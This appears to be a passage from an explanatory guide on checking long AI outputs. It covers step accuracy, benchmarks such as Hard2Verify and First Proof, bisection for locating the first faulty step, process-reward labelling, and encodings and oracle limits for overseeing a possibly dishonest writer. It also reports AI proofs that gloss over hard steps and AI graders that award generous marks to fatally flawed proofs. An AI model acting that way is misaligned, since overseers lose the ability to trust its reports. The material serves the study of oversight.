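Suppose each step of an N-step derivation has the same chance s of being wrong, and errors occur independently. Every step has to be right, so the chances multiply:

**chance that the whole is valid = (1 − s)^N**

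A model that gets 99% of its steps right will produce a valid 200-step derivation only about 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it will do so 82% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 64 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 53% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

When s is small, the result is close to e^(−Ns), where Ns is the average number of errors per output. For 95% of outputs to be valid, the model can make only about one error in every 20 outputs, whether an output has 64 steps or 1,000.

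N should count only the steps that the conclusion depends on. If 24 of the 64 steps belong to side remarks, 99% accuracy per step gives a 67% chance of a valid derivation instead of 53%. Proofs rarely mark which steps are needed. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have an AI model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and record which modules use which. A checker can then trace back from the proof's conclusion and ignore the modules it doesn't depend on.

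### When errors depend on each other

The product rule also works without independence, provided that each factor is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier steps are right. Once a chain contains one error, further errors can't make it less valid. Extra mistakes after the first one therefore raise a model's error rate without reducing the number of valid outputs.

Suppose four models each get 1% of their steps wrong, an average of two errors per 200-step derivation:

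| How the errors are spread | Valid derivations |
|---|---|
| Exactly two in every derivation | 0% |
| Independently | 13% |
| Twenty in one derivation out of 10 | 90% |
| Every step of one derivation out of 100 | 99% |

At a given step accuracy, almost any share of derivations can be valid, depending on how the errors cluster. Among the investment-memo agents, for example, Codex had the most contradicted claims, but they were clustered in the fewest memos.

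Clustering also makes the bad derivations easier to catch. A random sample of 20 steps has an 89% chance of including at least one error if the derivation contains twenty, but only a 19% chance if it contains two.

### How many clean steps would certify a derivation

Someone who wants to be 95% sure that a 200-step derivation is free of errors might try to rely on the model's track record. If errors are independent, 95% of such derivations will be valid when the error rate per step is:

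**1 − 0.95^(1/200) = 0.0256%**

That is about one wrong step in 3,900. To show at 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher, the checker needs to sample n steps and find no errors, where (1 − 0.000256)^n = 0.05. This gives an n of about 11,700, or about 16,700 if the checker recognises only 70% of errors.

The derivation has only 200 steps, so nearly all of the 11,700 steps would have to come from other derivations by the same model, on problems of similar difficulty. Sampling single steps also doesn't save any work. For an output of any length, the checker needs about 58 times as many clean steps as the output has. Reading 59 complete derivations without finding an error would give the same assurance.

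Reading the derivation itself takes much less work, even though catching a lone error means reading nearly all of it. A small random sample can give a good reason to reject a chain, but it can't show that the chain is valid unless the output has a special form that makes a single error visible in many places.

### Hard2Verify: 1,860 steps judged by experts

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most detailed evidence on step accuracy and whole-proof validity. The researchers gave 80 recent mathematics competition problems to three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models wrote their solutions as separate steps, without web search or a code interpreter. The researchers discarded solutions with a few long, dense steps or garbled output and kept 200, with 1,860 steps in total.

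The 52 annotators, most of whom had graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63. At about ten minutes a step, grading 11,700 steps would take roughly 1,900 hours.

The annotators judged 1,080 steps, or 58%, to be correct, but the published scores imply that 42 of the 200 solutions, or 21%, had no wrong step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest step accuracy, and GPT-5's lead over Gemini was larger for whole solutions than for single steps.

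Pandit and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier error, even if its own logic was sound. If a proof left out a case, there was no faulty line to mark, so the annotators marked the final step as wrong.

This rule makes errors cluster. With about nine steps per solution and 58% of steps correct, fewer than 1% of solutions would be fully correct if errors were independent, but 21% were. A chance of about 15% at each step of making the first error would be enough to produce that 21%. The annotators marked 42% of steps wrong, but many of those steps only inherited an earlier mistake, so the 42% should not be used in the product rule. Differences in difficulty between problems probably added to the clustering.

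The models usually started well and went wrong after a few steps, so most errors fell in the middle of the solutions. The raw error counts also drop at later steps because fewer solutions are that long.

The researchers then tested 29 AI systems as verifiers. The table shows five of them:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Flawed solutions rejected | First error located |
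|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 94% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 91% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 80% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 59% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 20% | 12% |

*(The last two columns are shares of the solutions that contained an error.)*

Rejecting a flawed solution is easier than judging its steps, because a verifier needs to flag only one step, even the wrong one. Finding the first error is much harder. The weaker verifiers failed mainly by approving almost everything. All three models that wrote the solutions caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily, which suggests that errors become harder to spot as the writer improves.

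### Results for newer models

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran newer verifiers on the same 200 solutions. They scored each verifier out of 100 using Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the original instructions, close to GPT-5's 85.8. With the researchers' own instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and caught 62.5% of the wrong steps. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120B, an older and much cheaper model, beat Opus 4.6 once the copies had pooled their findings.

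Harder proofs are more likely to contain errors. Kong and colleagues gave models proof problems from university courses and doctoral exams, and scored the proofs with a verifier trained on expert labels. GPT-5.5 wrote valid proofs for 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones. When it checked other proofs, it accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 73% of the invalid ones, but it rejected only 55% of the invalid ones for a sound reason.

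A correct final answer is weak evidence of a valid proof. For *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote research-level problems and graded models' proofs from 0 to 3. GPT-5.4 gave a complete proof for 49% of the problems, made partial progress on 42%, and made no progress on 9%. It scored 75% on the questions with definite answers that accompanied some of the problems.

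In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), experts refereed 39 AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems. For seven of the problems, at least one of the four AI systems produced a passing solution. Referees repeatedly noticed that the solutions worked through routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Such a proof can have very high step accuracy because most of its steps are easy. A random sample will mostly contain easy steps too, so it makes sense to pick out the hardest steps and read all of them.

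Flawed research proofs may contain very few mistakes. Barkallah and colleagues collected 13 First Proof solutions that every referee had sent back for major revisions. The referees found 24 errors in them, an average of fewer than two per proof. The researchers' method, using GPT-5.5 and the modular format, found 66% of these errors in one pass, compared with 54% when the model read the original proof. With only 13 proofs, the difference is uncertain.

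### Chains, collections and redundant arguments

The right score for an output depends on how its parts combine.

In a *chain*, such as a proof, each part relies on earlier ones, and one gap can invalidate the whole. The suitable score is all-correct, which is 1 if every needed step holds and 0 otherwise. A model's all-correct score is the share of its outputs that are valid throughout.

AI graders often give partial credit to invalid chains of reasoning. According to *QEDBENCH* (2026), AI judges treat a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements", and may point out a fatal flaw yet still award generous marks. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a solution that applied a valid theorem to a graph the student had defined wrongly. An ordinary AI grader added up credit for the separate parts and ignored that the later ones depended on the wrong definition. Grading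 the solution several times didn't help, because the marks clustered around the same wrong value. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that AI graders gave credit to an AI system's proofs for two problems at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the official graders gave each proof only one point out of seven.

In a *collection*, such as a survey of a field or a list of product facts, each part can stand without the others and the damage from errors adds up. The suitable score is weighted harm, the sum of the harm from each false claim. Suppose one 200-claim report has ten wrong dates that each do 1 unit of harm, and another of the same length has a single wrong drug dose that does 50. The second report is more accurate (99.5% correct against 95%) but does more harm (50 units against 10). If all errors are equally harmful, weighted harm ranks reports in the same order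 as the number of errors.

In a *redundant argument*, several independent arguments support the same conclusion, so the conclusion can stand even if one of them fails. Suppose there are three such arguments of 20 steps each, and any one of them would be enough. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, each argument holds 82% of the time, and at least one of the three holds 99.4% of the time. A single chain of 60 steps would hold only 55% of the time. The share of arguments that are correct is a suitable score because it shows how much support is left. If two of the three fail, the conclusion still stands, but an error in the third would leave it without support.

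The lines of support have to be separate. If all three arguments depend on the same premise, and it has a 5% chance of being false, the conclusion can't be more than 95% safe. Three studies that reanalyse the same dataset have this weakness.

Most long outputs are mixtures. The 200-claim report is mainly a collection, but its recommendation depends on 15 of the claims. If the recommendation needs all 15 and each is 99% likely to be true, there is a 14% chance that at least one is false and the recommendation loses its basis. Those 15 claims need an all-correct score, while the other 185 can have a weighted score. The agent's record can also contain redundant parts, since a failed search does no harm if the agent tries another.

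### Errors that can be repaired

One objection to all-correct scoring is that many errors in proofs are easy to fix. Published proofs contain slips too, and mathematicians don't discard a theorem because of a misplaced sign. If a share r of errors can be repaired, the chance that a derivation has no fatal error is:

**(1 − s × (1 − r))^N**

With 200 steps and 99% accuracy per step, a solution has a 13% chance of containing no errors. If four in five errors can be repaired, the chance that it contains no unrepairable error is 67%. Hard2Verify asked its annotators to record every error, however minor, so some of the solutions it counts as flawed would probably need only small corrections.

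Both kinds of error appear in corrections to mathematics papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors later corrected a faulty result. In one, a miscalculation in a lemma left the main results unchanged. In another, the author wrote that a faulty lemma affected the main result, and that it was no longer known whether that result was true.

To tell fixable gaps from fatal errors, Kong and colleagues' experts asked whether an error invalidates the whole argument. Abouzaid and colleagues asked their referees the more practical question of whether they were so confident a competent mathematician could fix the gap that they wouldn't need to see the correction. If so, the solution needs minor revisions and passes. Otherwise it needs major revisions, or should be rejected if its strategy is not clearly salvageable.

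Judgements still differ on borderline proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that such cases among the First Proof solutions left the final scores slightly uncertain. AI verifiers also have trouble telling valid proofs from invalid ones. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, 94 of them because it was too strict about matters such as conventional omissions and harmless notation.

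A short false statement can invalidate a whole solution. Wang and colleagues describe a model-generated solution containing the false claim that every root of a certain polynomial, apart from 1, has absolute value below 1. In the simplest instance, the polynomial is r² + r − 2, which also has the root −2. One case of the solution used this claim to show that the gaps between terms of a sequence eventually become constant, and the rest of that case relied on it.

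Some evidence that flawed proofs are easy to repair is weaker than it looks. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 errors in AI-written proofs, and the AI system then produced acceptable proofs in all 26 cases by writing them again. This shows that it could prove the statements, not that the original arguments needed only small fixes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found about 33 errors per proof in one model's work, mostly in syntax, and argues that fixing such errors can't make up for the lack of a sound core.

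Someone also has to find a repairable error before it can be fixed. The scoring for First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, took this work into account. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank answer or an honestly labelled partial result received zero. A solution could still pass with minor errors that were easy to correct.

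A checker who finds a faulty step in the 64-step derivation should therefore ask for a corrected step before deciding how serious the fault is. If the corrected step proves exactly what the original stated, the later steps can stay as they are. If it proves something weaker, the checker has to recheck every later step that uses it.

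## Finding the first faulty step

Sometimes the checker already knows that an output has failed. A derivation may end in a value that contradicts a measurement, or an agent's program may crash when the user runs it. The checker then has to find the first faulty step, since many later steps may be wrong only because they rely on it.

If exactly one of the derivation's 64 steps is faulty and the checker reads the steps in random order until they find it, they will read 32.5 steps on average. Reading from the start takes just as long on average if the fault is equally likely to be anywhere. *Bisection*, which repeatedly halves the part of the output that could contain the first fault, takes six checks.

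### How bisection works

Each check in a bisection is a *prefix check*, a judgement of whether everything up to a given step is sound. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. Treat every step as a candidate for the first fault.
2. Check the prefix that ends at the middle candidate.
3. If that prefix is sound, the first fault comes later, so rule out every candidate up to and including the middle one. If it is unsound, rule out every candidate after the middle one.
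4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

Suppose the first faulty step is step 23:

| Check | Steps in the prefix | Verdict | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | unsound | 1–32 |
| 2 | 1–16 | sound | 17–32 |
| 3 | 1–24 | unsound | 17–24 |
| 4 | 1–20 | sound | 21–24 |
| 5 | 1–22 | sound | 23–24 |
| 6 | 1–23 | unsound | 23 |

Finding the first faulty step in an output of N steps takes log₂ N checks, rounded up, which is 10 for the 1,000-action record and 20 for a record of a million actions.

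*Fail Fast* (2015) describes how programmers use the same method to find the change that introduced a bug. They run the failing test on the version halfway between the last version known to work and one that fails, then repeat on the half that contains the faulty change. Recursive debate, in which AI systems argue over smaller and smaller parts of an answer, narrows a dispute in a similar way.

### What bisection needs

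Bisection needs a known failure at the end. If all 64 steps are sound, six correct verdicts of "sound" will still leave step 64 as the only candidate for the first faulty step.

The search also needs a test that, once it fails at one step, fails at every later step. "Is every step so far sound?" meets this condition because a longer prefix still contains the faulty step, but "is the current result right?" may not. In the earlier example of a sign error, the result of step 12 is wrong, the result of step 13 is right because squaring removes the sign, and the result of step 14 is wrong again. A checker who tests the result of step 13 will conclude that the first error comes later. The search can then end at step 14, which follows correctly from step 12.

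A checker who judges only the middle step can't tell which half to search next. Suppose they read step 32 by itself and find that it follows from the lines it uses. The fault could still be in any of the 31 steps before it or the 32 after it, so the check has ruled out one step instead of half of them. If step 32 doesn't follow, the checker has found a fault, but there may be an earlier one.

However, checking a prefix may take as much work as reading all of it. The six prefixes in the table contain 137 steps in total, and the average total over all possible positions of the fault is 192, three times the length of the derivation. A person who reads steps 1 to 32 closely enough to judge them all will also usually notice which one is wrong, so there is no need to bisect further.

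Bisection therefore saves work mainly when the checker can test the state at the midpoint without reading how the writer got there. If someone saved the agent's files after every action, running a test on the files from action 500 takes no longer than running it on the final ones. In a derivation, the checker can put numbers into an intermediate formula and compare the result with a separate calculation. In a set of accounts, they can compare a subtotal with the bank statement.

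The test has to be one that the work should already pass at the step being checked. A half-finished program fails many tests only because the agent hasn't written the rest yet. If a task should never delete customers, a better test is whether the customer table still has all its rows, because the work should pass that test at every step.

### When a check gives the wrong answer

After one wrong verdict, an ordinary bisection continues in the half that doesn't contain the first fault, and no later check can correct the mistake. If each prefix check is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

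The simplest remedy is to repeat each check and go with the majority. With three independent checks, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, so all six majorities are right about 84% of the time:

| Checks at each point | Majority right | Search finds the first fault | Checks needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 53% | 6 |
| Up to 3 | 97.2% | 84% | 13 |
| Up to 5 | 99.1% | 95% | 20 |

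*(The averages assume that the checker stops at each point once the majority is certain.)*

Repeating a check helps only if the verdicts are independent, and repeated verdicts from one AI model may not be. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small model look for the first error in 200 pieces of step-by-step reasoning. A single answer was right 51.6% of the time, and the most common of 241 answers was right 51.0% of the time. For 90 of the 200 problems, the model gave the same answer all 241 times. Asking a different model or a person, or using a different kind of test, is likely to help more than asking the same model again.

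Reading the step where the search ends is another safeguard that takes little effort. Suppose the first fault is in step 23, but the first check wrongly passes steps 1 to 32. If all the later verdicts are right, the search ends at step 33. The checker reads that step, finds it sound, and knows that one of the verdicts was wrong. The verdict on steps 1 to 32 is the obvious one to recheck, because it ruled out everything before step 33.

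### Noisy binary search

*Noisy binary search* allows for wrong verdicts without repeating every check a fixed number of times. The checker keeps a probability that each step is the first faulty one, instead of ruling steps out. Each of the 64 steps starts at 1/64. The checker tests the prefix that divides the total probability as evenly as possible, then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

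With a 90% reliable check, a verdict of "unsound" on steps 1 to 32 multiplies the probability that each of those steps is the first faulty one by 1.8, and multiplies that probability for each later step by 0.2. The first half now has 90% of the total probability, so the point that divides the total evenly is near step 18 rather than step 16, and the checker tests there next. If later verdicts conflict with the first one, the probability of the second half rises again and the search returns to it.

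Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, trace the problem to a 1974 paper by Burnashev and Zigangirov. The number of checks depends on how much information each one provides. A perfect yes-or-no answer can provide one bit, and finding one step among 64 takes six bits. If each answer has a probability p of being wrong, it provides at most:

**1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits**

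At p = 10% each check gives 0.53 bits, so the search needs about 6/0.53, or 11, checks. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that for long lists no method can do much better on average. If the checker accepts a probability δ of picking the wrong step, the minimum average number of checks is about (1 − δ) times the number of bits needed, divided by the information per check.

Short outputs don't get close to this limit. On 64 steps, the 1974 method guarantees a 95% chance of success with an average of about 25 checks or fewer. Repeating each check up to five times and taking the majority result achieves the same with 20 checks. Repetition is also much easier to do by hand. In Gretta and Price's experiments, their improved algorithm beat repetition on lists of at least 1,000 items, and repetition needed 2.3 times as many checks on a list of a billion. They also mention another researcher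 who used noisy binary search to find a faulty software change with unreliable tests.

Gretta and Price's version also allows for checks that become less reliable close to the target. This seems likely in proofs, because a prefix that runs 30 steps past a mistake may contain an absurd result, while one that stops just after the mistake may look fine. A sensible compromise is to stop bisecting early and read the remaining candidates in order. For example, four prefix checks narrow 64 steps to four.

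### OmegaPRM: testing a prefix by completing it

Training a process reward model requires a huge number of reasoning steps labeled correct or incorrect. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 1.5 million such labels without human annotators. Their method, OmegaPRM, takes wrong solutions to problems with known answers and uses binary search to find the first faulty step in each.

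To find the first faulty step in a wrong solution, OmegaPRM cuts the solution at its midpoint and has a language model, called the *completer*, finish the first half several times. If any completion reaches the right answer, the method treats the first half as sound and searches the second half the same way. If none does, it searches the first half. With eight completions at each point, a 64-step solution takes 48 completions, compared with 512 for testing every step. A reward model trained on the resulting labels, combined with a form of voting, raised the score of a Gemini Pro model of the time from 51% to 69.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

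The bisection can miss the first faulty step because a completer can notice a mistake and recover from it. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution with an obvious error in step 6 from which the completer still reached the right answer. OmegaPRM would count the first six steps as sound and look for the error in later steps.

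The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where the completer may fail even from a sound prefix. As *SCAN* (2025) explains, completions measure how well the completer can reach the answer from a given step, not whether the step is correct.

Running more completions reduces the risk of marking a sound prefix as faulty but raises the risk of missing an error. If the completer recovers from a certain error 10% of the time, the chance that at least one completion succeeds and hides the error is 57% with 8 completions and 81% with 16. If the completer succeeds 5% of the time from a sound prefix, the chance that every completion fails and the method wrongly marks the prefix as faulty is 66% with 8 completions and 44% with 16.

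*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes the "any success" rule, called hard estimation, from soft estimation, which records the share of completions that succeed. Soft estimation can reveal an error that hard estimation misses. If 80% of completions succeed before a step and 10% after it, the step probably contains an error.

Sun and colleagues compare the completer's chance of success after a step with its chance when it starts from the question alone. They mark the step as wrong if the chance has fallen to half or less of its starting value. They found that first errors come earlier in hard problems than in easy ones, so their search starts before the midpoint for hard problems and after it for easy ones. This starting rule and a flexible number of completions together reduced the computation by 64% compared with testing the steps in order.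 In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) start with 6 completions at each point and use up to 32 where the estimate remains uncertain.

Another approach is to compare two methods of locating the error. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes keeping a solution only if an AI judge and the completions agree on where the error is. About 40% of 860,000 examples passed. A model trained on these examples located errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the whole set, and much better than one trained on the completion-based labels alone.

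The first error in a solution may do no harm if a later step corrects it. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore labels both the steps that build on a flawed premise and the point where the solution recovers. Someone who wants to know why a result is wrong should look for the first error that no later step corrected.

### Locating errors in AI proofs

When a problem asks only for a proof, there is no final answer to compare completions with, so recent systems have AI models read the steps instead. The Hard2Verify results showed that finding the first error this way is harder than judging the proof as a whole.

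FaithSieve, the system that Wang and colleagues built, combines step-by-step reading with the proof checker Lean. It works in stages:

1. A language model splits each written step into smaller inferences and records what the proof has established, and what remains to prove, before and after each one.
2. The model scores every inference for suspicion. The system picks the earliest suspicious one and up to six before it, because a mistake may become noticeable only after later steps have used it.
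3. The model translates these inferences into formal statements, and a separate check compares each statement's meaning with the original. Lean then tries to prove or refute the statements that pass. A simple calculator handles pure arithmetic.
4. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a language model weighs up everything and makes the decision.

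The researchers tested FaithSieve on proofs that GPT-4o, an older model, had written for 350 olympiad-style and 200 university-level problems. Doctoral students in mathematics marked the first faulty step in each flawed proof. Using GPT-5.4 as its language model, FaithSieve either found that step or correctly judged the proof sound for 81.4% of the olympiad proofs and 84.5% of the university ones. GPT-5.4 alone did so for 72.3% and 75.0%.

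These scores mix two abilities, since many of the proofs were valid. The published counts make it possible to separate them:

| Proofs | Valid ones accepted: GPT-5.4 alone | FaithSieve | First error located in flawed ones: GPT-5.4 alone | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | 78% | 91% | 68% | 74% |
| University | 83% | 93% | 60% | 69% |

More than half of the improvement came from accepting valid proofs that GPT-5.4 alone had rejected. FaithSieve still missed the location of the error in more than a quarter of the flawed proofs, usually after correctly classifying the proof as wrong. It also used about 137 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.4 alone.

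Splitting the steps mattered most. Without it, the olympiad score fell from 81.4% to 60.9%, below that of GPT-5.4 alone. Without the check on meaning, the score fell to 70.9%, because Lean can prove a statement that differs from the one in the proof. The check still missed many of these differences. Human experts compared 135 formal statements with the originals and found 20 that didn't match, and the check had accepted 13 of those.

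In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), an AI agent must write out each step as a full argument, instead of using Lean, and list which facts come from the proof and which from outside. It can approve a step only if every outside fact has a proof or a precise source, and it can call a step flawed only if it can state the flaw. It rejects a proof after five rounds in a row without progress.

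Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs for research problems from the First Proof project. It found a real flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. The three wrong rejections involved conventions that specialists leave unstated, such as the assumption that certain groups are linear.

The same underlying model also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, 9 invalid and 9 valid, when it simply read them one sentence at a time. It got 15 or 16 right when it judged each proof as a whole. Careful sequential reading may account for most of the gain, while the stricter rules mainly replaced a missed flaw with a false alarm. The proofs and expert comments were also public. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a one-line instruction to look for flaws, and Sun suspects that it had seen the material in training.

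The modular format that Barkallah and colleagues use avoids the growing workload of prefix checks. Their verifier judges each module on the assumption that the modules it relies on are correct, so each check covers about the same amount of text however long the proof is. A checker can also trace a failure back through the links between modules to a faulty module whose own supporting modules are all sound.

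In the test on First Proof solutions, an error counted as found only if the verifier correctly identified both where it was and why it was wrong. The verifier found more errors when the proofs were in the modular format, and about 77% of the errors it reported were real in either format. Repeated runs raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71% with the modular format, but hardly helped with the original proofs. On the 100 corrected mathematics papers, a smaller model still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

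### Locating errors in agents' records

Agents' records can be far longer than proofs, and an AI judge may not read all of one. For *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, and people identified the first error that mattered in each. AI judges tended to settle on a plausible cause early and leave much of the evidence unread.

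As a remedy, the researchers told the judge three more times to challenge its own answer and look at evidence it hadn't examined. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's score for diagnosing the error from 0.471 to 0.608 out of 1, while just asking it to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, however, either instruction raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569. On short records, where the judge had already seen nearly everything, the extra rounds often turned right answers into wrong ones.

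Finding the first harmful passage remained difficult. In a separate set of 33 records from research agents, Opus 4.8 located it in 5 records with the extra searching, up from 3, and GPT-5.5 located it in 8, up from 6. These models are no longer the newest, but such low scores are a good reason for a person to confirm any step that an AI judge blames.

One way to confirm a suspected step is to correct it and see whether the task then succeeds. *FALAT* defines the decisive error as the step that, if replaced with a correct one, would lead to a correct final output once the later steps adapt. If the agent's saved files are available, the checker can run this test by restarting the agent from the corrected state. A successful run is only moderate evidence, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, so the checker should also restart it a few times without the correction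 for comparison.

### Choosing a method

A checker who wants to know whether an output has errors, or how common they are, should take a random sample. Bisection can't be used for either purpose, because it starts from a presumed failure and finds only one fault at a time.

If the output has definitely failed and the checker wants to know where, bisection is the best choice, provided that the intermediate states are easy to test and every state after the first bad one also tests as bad. An agent's record with saved files often meets both conditions, as does a long calculation with results that the checker can verify separately. The 200-claim report usually doesn't, because most of its claims don't build on one another.

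Without such a test, the checker should read the steps in order. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes both procedures for an AI judge checking a record of agents' work. One repeatedly halves the record, while the other shows the judge one more entry at a time until it reports an error. A person reading in order can save time by skipping steps that the failed result doesn't depend on.

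Once the writer has corrected the first fault and the steps that relied on it, the checker should test the final result again. If the result is still wrong, another fault remains.

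## Outputs written so that a few random checks suffice

Bisection starts from a visible failure. Without one, the chance that a random sample catches a single critical error is only n/N, the share of units that the checker reads. That limit applies when the error can be detected in only one unit. Computer scientists have found ways to write out a piece of work so that one error spoils a large share of it, and a few random checks will then expose the error.

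### How an encoding spreads an error

Suppose a writer reports three yes-or-no results, a, b and c, as 1s and 0s, and one is wrong. A checker who looks up the right value of one result, picked at random, finds the error a third of the time. Now suppose the writer must also report every sum of the results, writing 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even:

| | a | b | c | a+b | a+c | b+c | a+b+c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
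| All correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The error in b changes four of the seven entries, because b appears in four of them. Any other error, or combination of errors, also changes exactly four. Checking one entry at random now finds the error 57% of the time.

The advantage grows with length. If the writer encodes 64 results this way, one look finds any error about half the time, compared with 1.6% for the plain list. Seven looks find it 99% of the time. The full table of sums would be too long to write out, but polynomials give much shorter encodings. The writer can treat the 64 results as points on the graph of a polynomial of degree 63 or less and list its values at 6,400 places. Two different polynomials of that degree agree in at most 63 places, so a wrong result changes at least 99% of the list.

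If a dishonest writer changes b but leaves the sums alone, the table's entries become inconsistent. The checker can detect this without knowing any of the right values, by reading three entries such as b, c and b+c and testing whether the first two add up to the third. A table that passes nearly all such tests must be close to a genuine encoding of something. A few wrong entries do no harm, since the checker can work out b from other entries, such as c and b+c.

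Sums can also expose a bad step in a proof. Suppose each step of the 64-step derivation has a formula that equals 0 if the step is right and 1 if it is wrong. The checker tosses a coin for each step and adds up the values of the steps that came up heads. If every step is right, the total is always 0. If any step is wrong, the total is odd half the time, however many others are wrong. By comparison, if only one step is wrong, a checker who reads one step at random has a 1 in 64 chance of finding it. The checker can't trust the writer to report these totals, so the encoding has to let the checker compute them from a few entries.

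### The PCP theorem

A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a proof encoded along these lines. Sanjeev Arora and others proved the PCP theorem in the 1990s. It covers any claim whose proof a computer could check in a reasonable time (one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length). The writer can encode such a proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that three bits are enough for a meaningful check. If the claim is false, anything the writer produces will fail the check with at least some fixed probability. Repeating the check makes the chance of being fooled as small as the checker likes. If one check catches a false claim half the time, ten will miss it about once in a thousand.

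The checker reads the same number of bits for a proof of 64 steps as for a proof of a million. As with other checks on an untrusted writer, the writer must commit to the encoded proof before the checker draws the bits to read.

The claim has to be fully formal, because the encoding turns every rule of the proof into equations. A step such as "line 12 follows from lines 3 and 9" can become an equation if all three lines are in a formal language, but a judgement such as "this paragraph fairly summarises its source" can't be turned into one.

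### When correctness rests on human judgement

To study outputs that only people can judge, researchers model human judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings nobody can see. An oracle can also stand for the web or a laboratory test. Researchers then evaluate an output with a calculation that combines the oracle's answers to many questions. For example, a contract of 200 clauses might be acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every clause.

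Encoding doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the lawyer would reject clause 137, but the writer records it as approved and then encodes the 200 recorded answers flawlessly. The false answer will affect much of the encoding, but the entries will still be consistent with one another. The record conflicts only with the lawyer's opinion, so the checker can discover the error only by asking the lawyer about clause 137.

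Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no protocol with a single writer can avoid this in general. (ROM stands for random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers follow no pattern.) For some calculations of t steps, the number of questions the checker asks the oracle must grow in proportion to t. This holds even if the checker can question the writer over many rounds and the protocol only has to resist cheats with limited computing power.

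The proof compares two situations that differ in a single oracle answer, where the right verdict is "accept" in one and "reject" in the other. In the contract example, the lawyer approves all 200 clauses in the first situation and rejects clause 137 in the second. A cheating writer in the second situation acts as an honest writer would in the first, pretending that the lawyer approved clause 137. The checker receives the same messages in both situations and can tell them apart only by asking about that clause. With 20 questions, the checker asks about it one time in ten, which is the n/N limit again.

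The theorem rules out a method that works for every calculation and every oracle, but not methods that assume more. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes three such assumptions: the conclusion still holds if some answers are wrong, an honest opponent challenges the writer, or the oracle signs its answers.

The simplest method is signing. For example, a laboratory could digitally sign each test result. The writer would then prove formally that it holds signed results and that the conclusion follows from them, so the checker wouldn't have to repeat any tests. The checker must trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to keep its signing key secret. Signing works well for answers that someone has to produce anyway, but it saves little if a lawyer has to read all 200 clauses just to sign them.

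Chiesa and colleagues designed their version for confidential material, which spot-checks can expose. For example, a company that lets a partner re-test a new drug molecule has to reveal the molecule.

### Conclusions that survive a few wrong judgements

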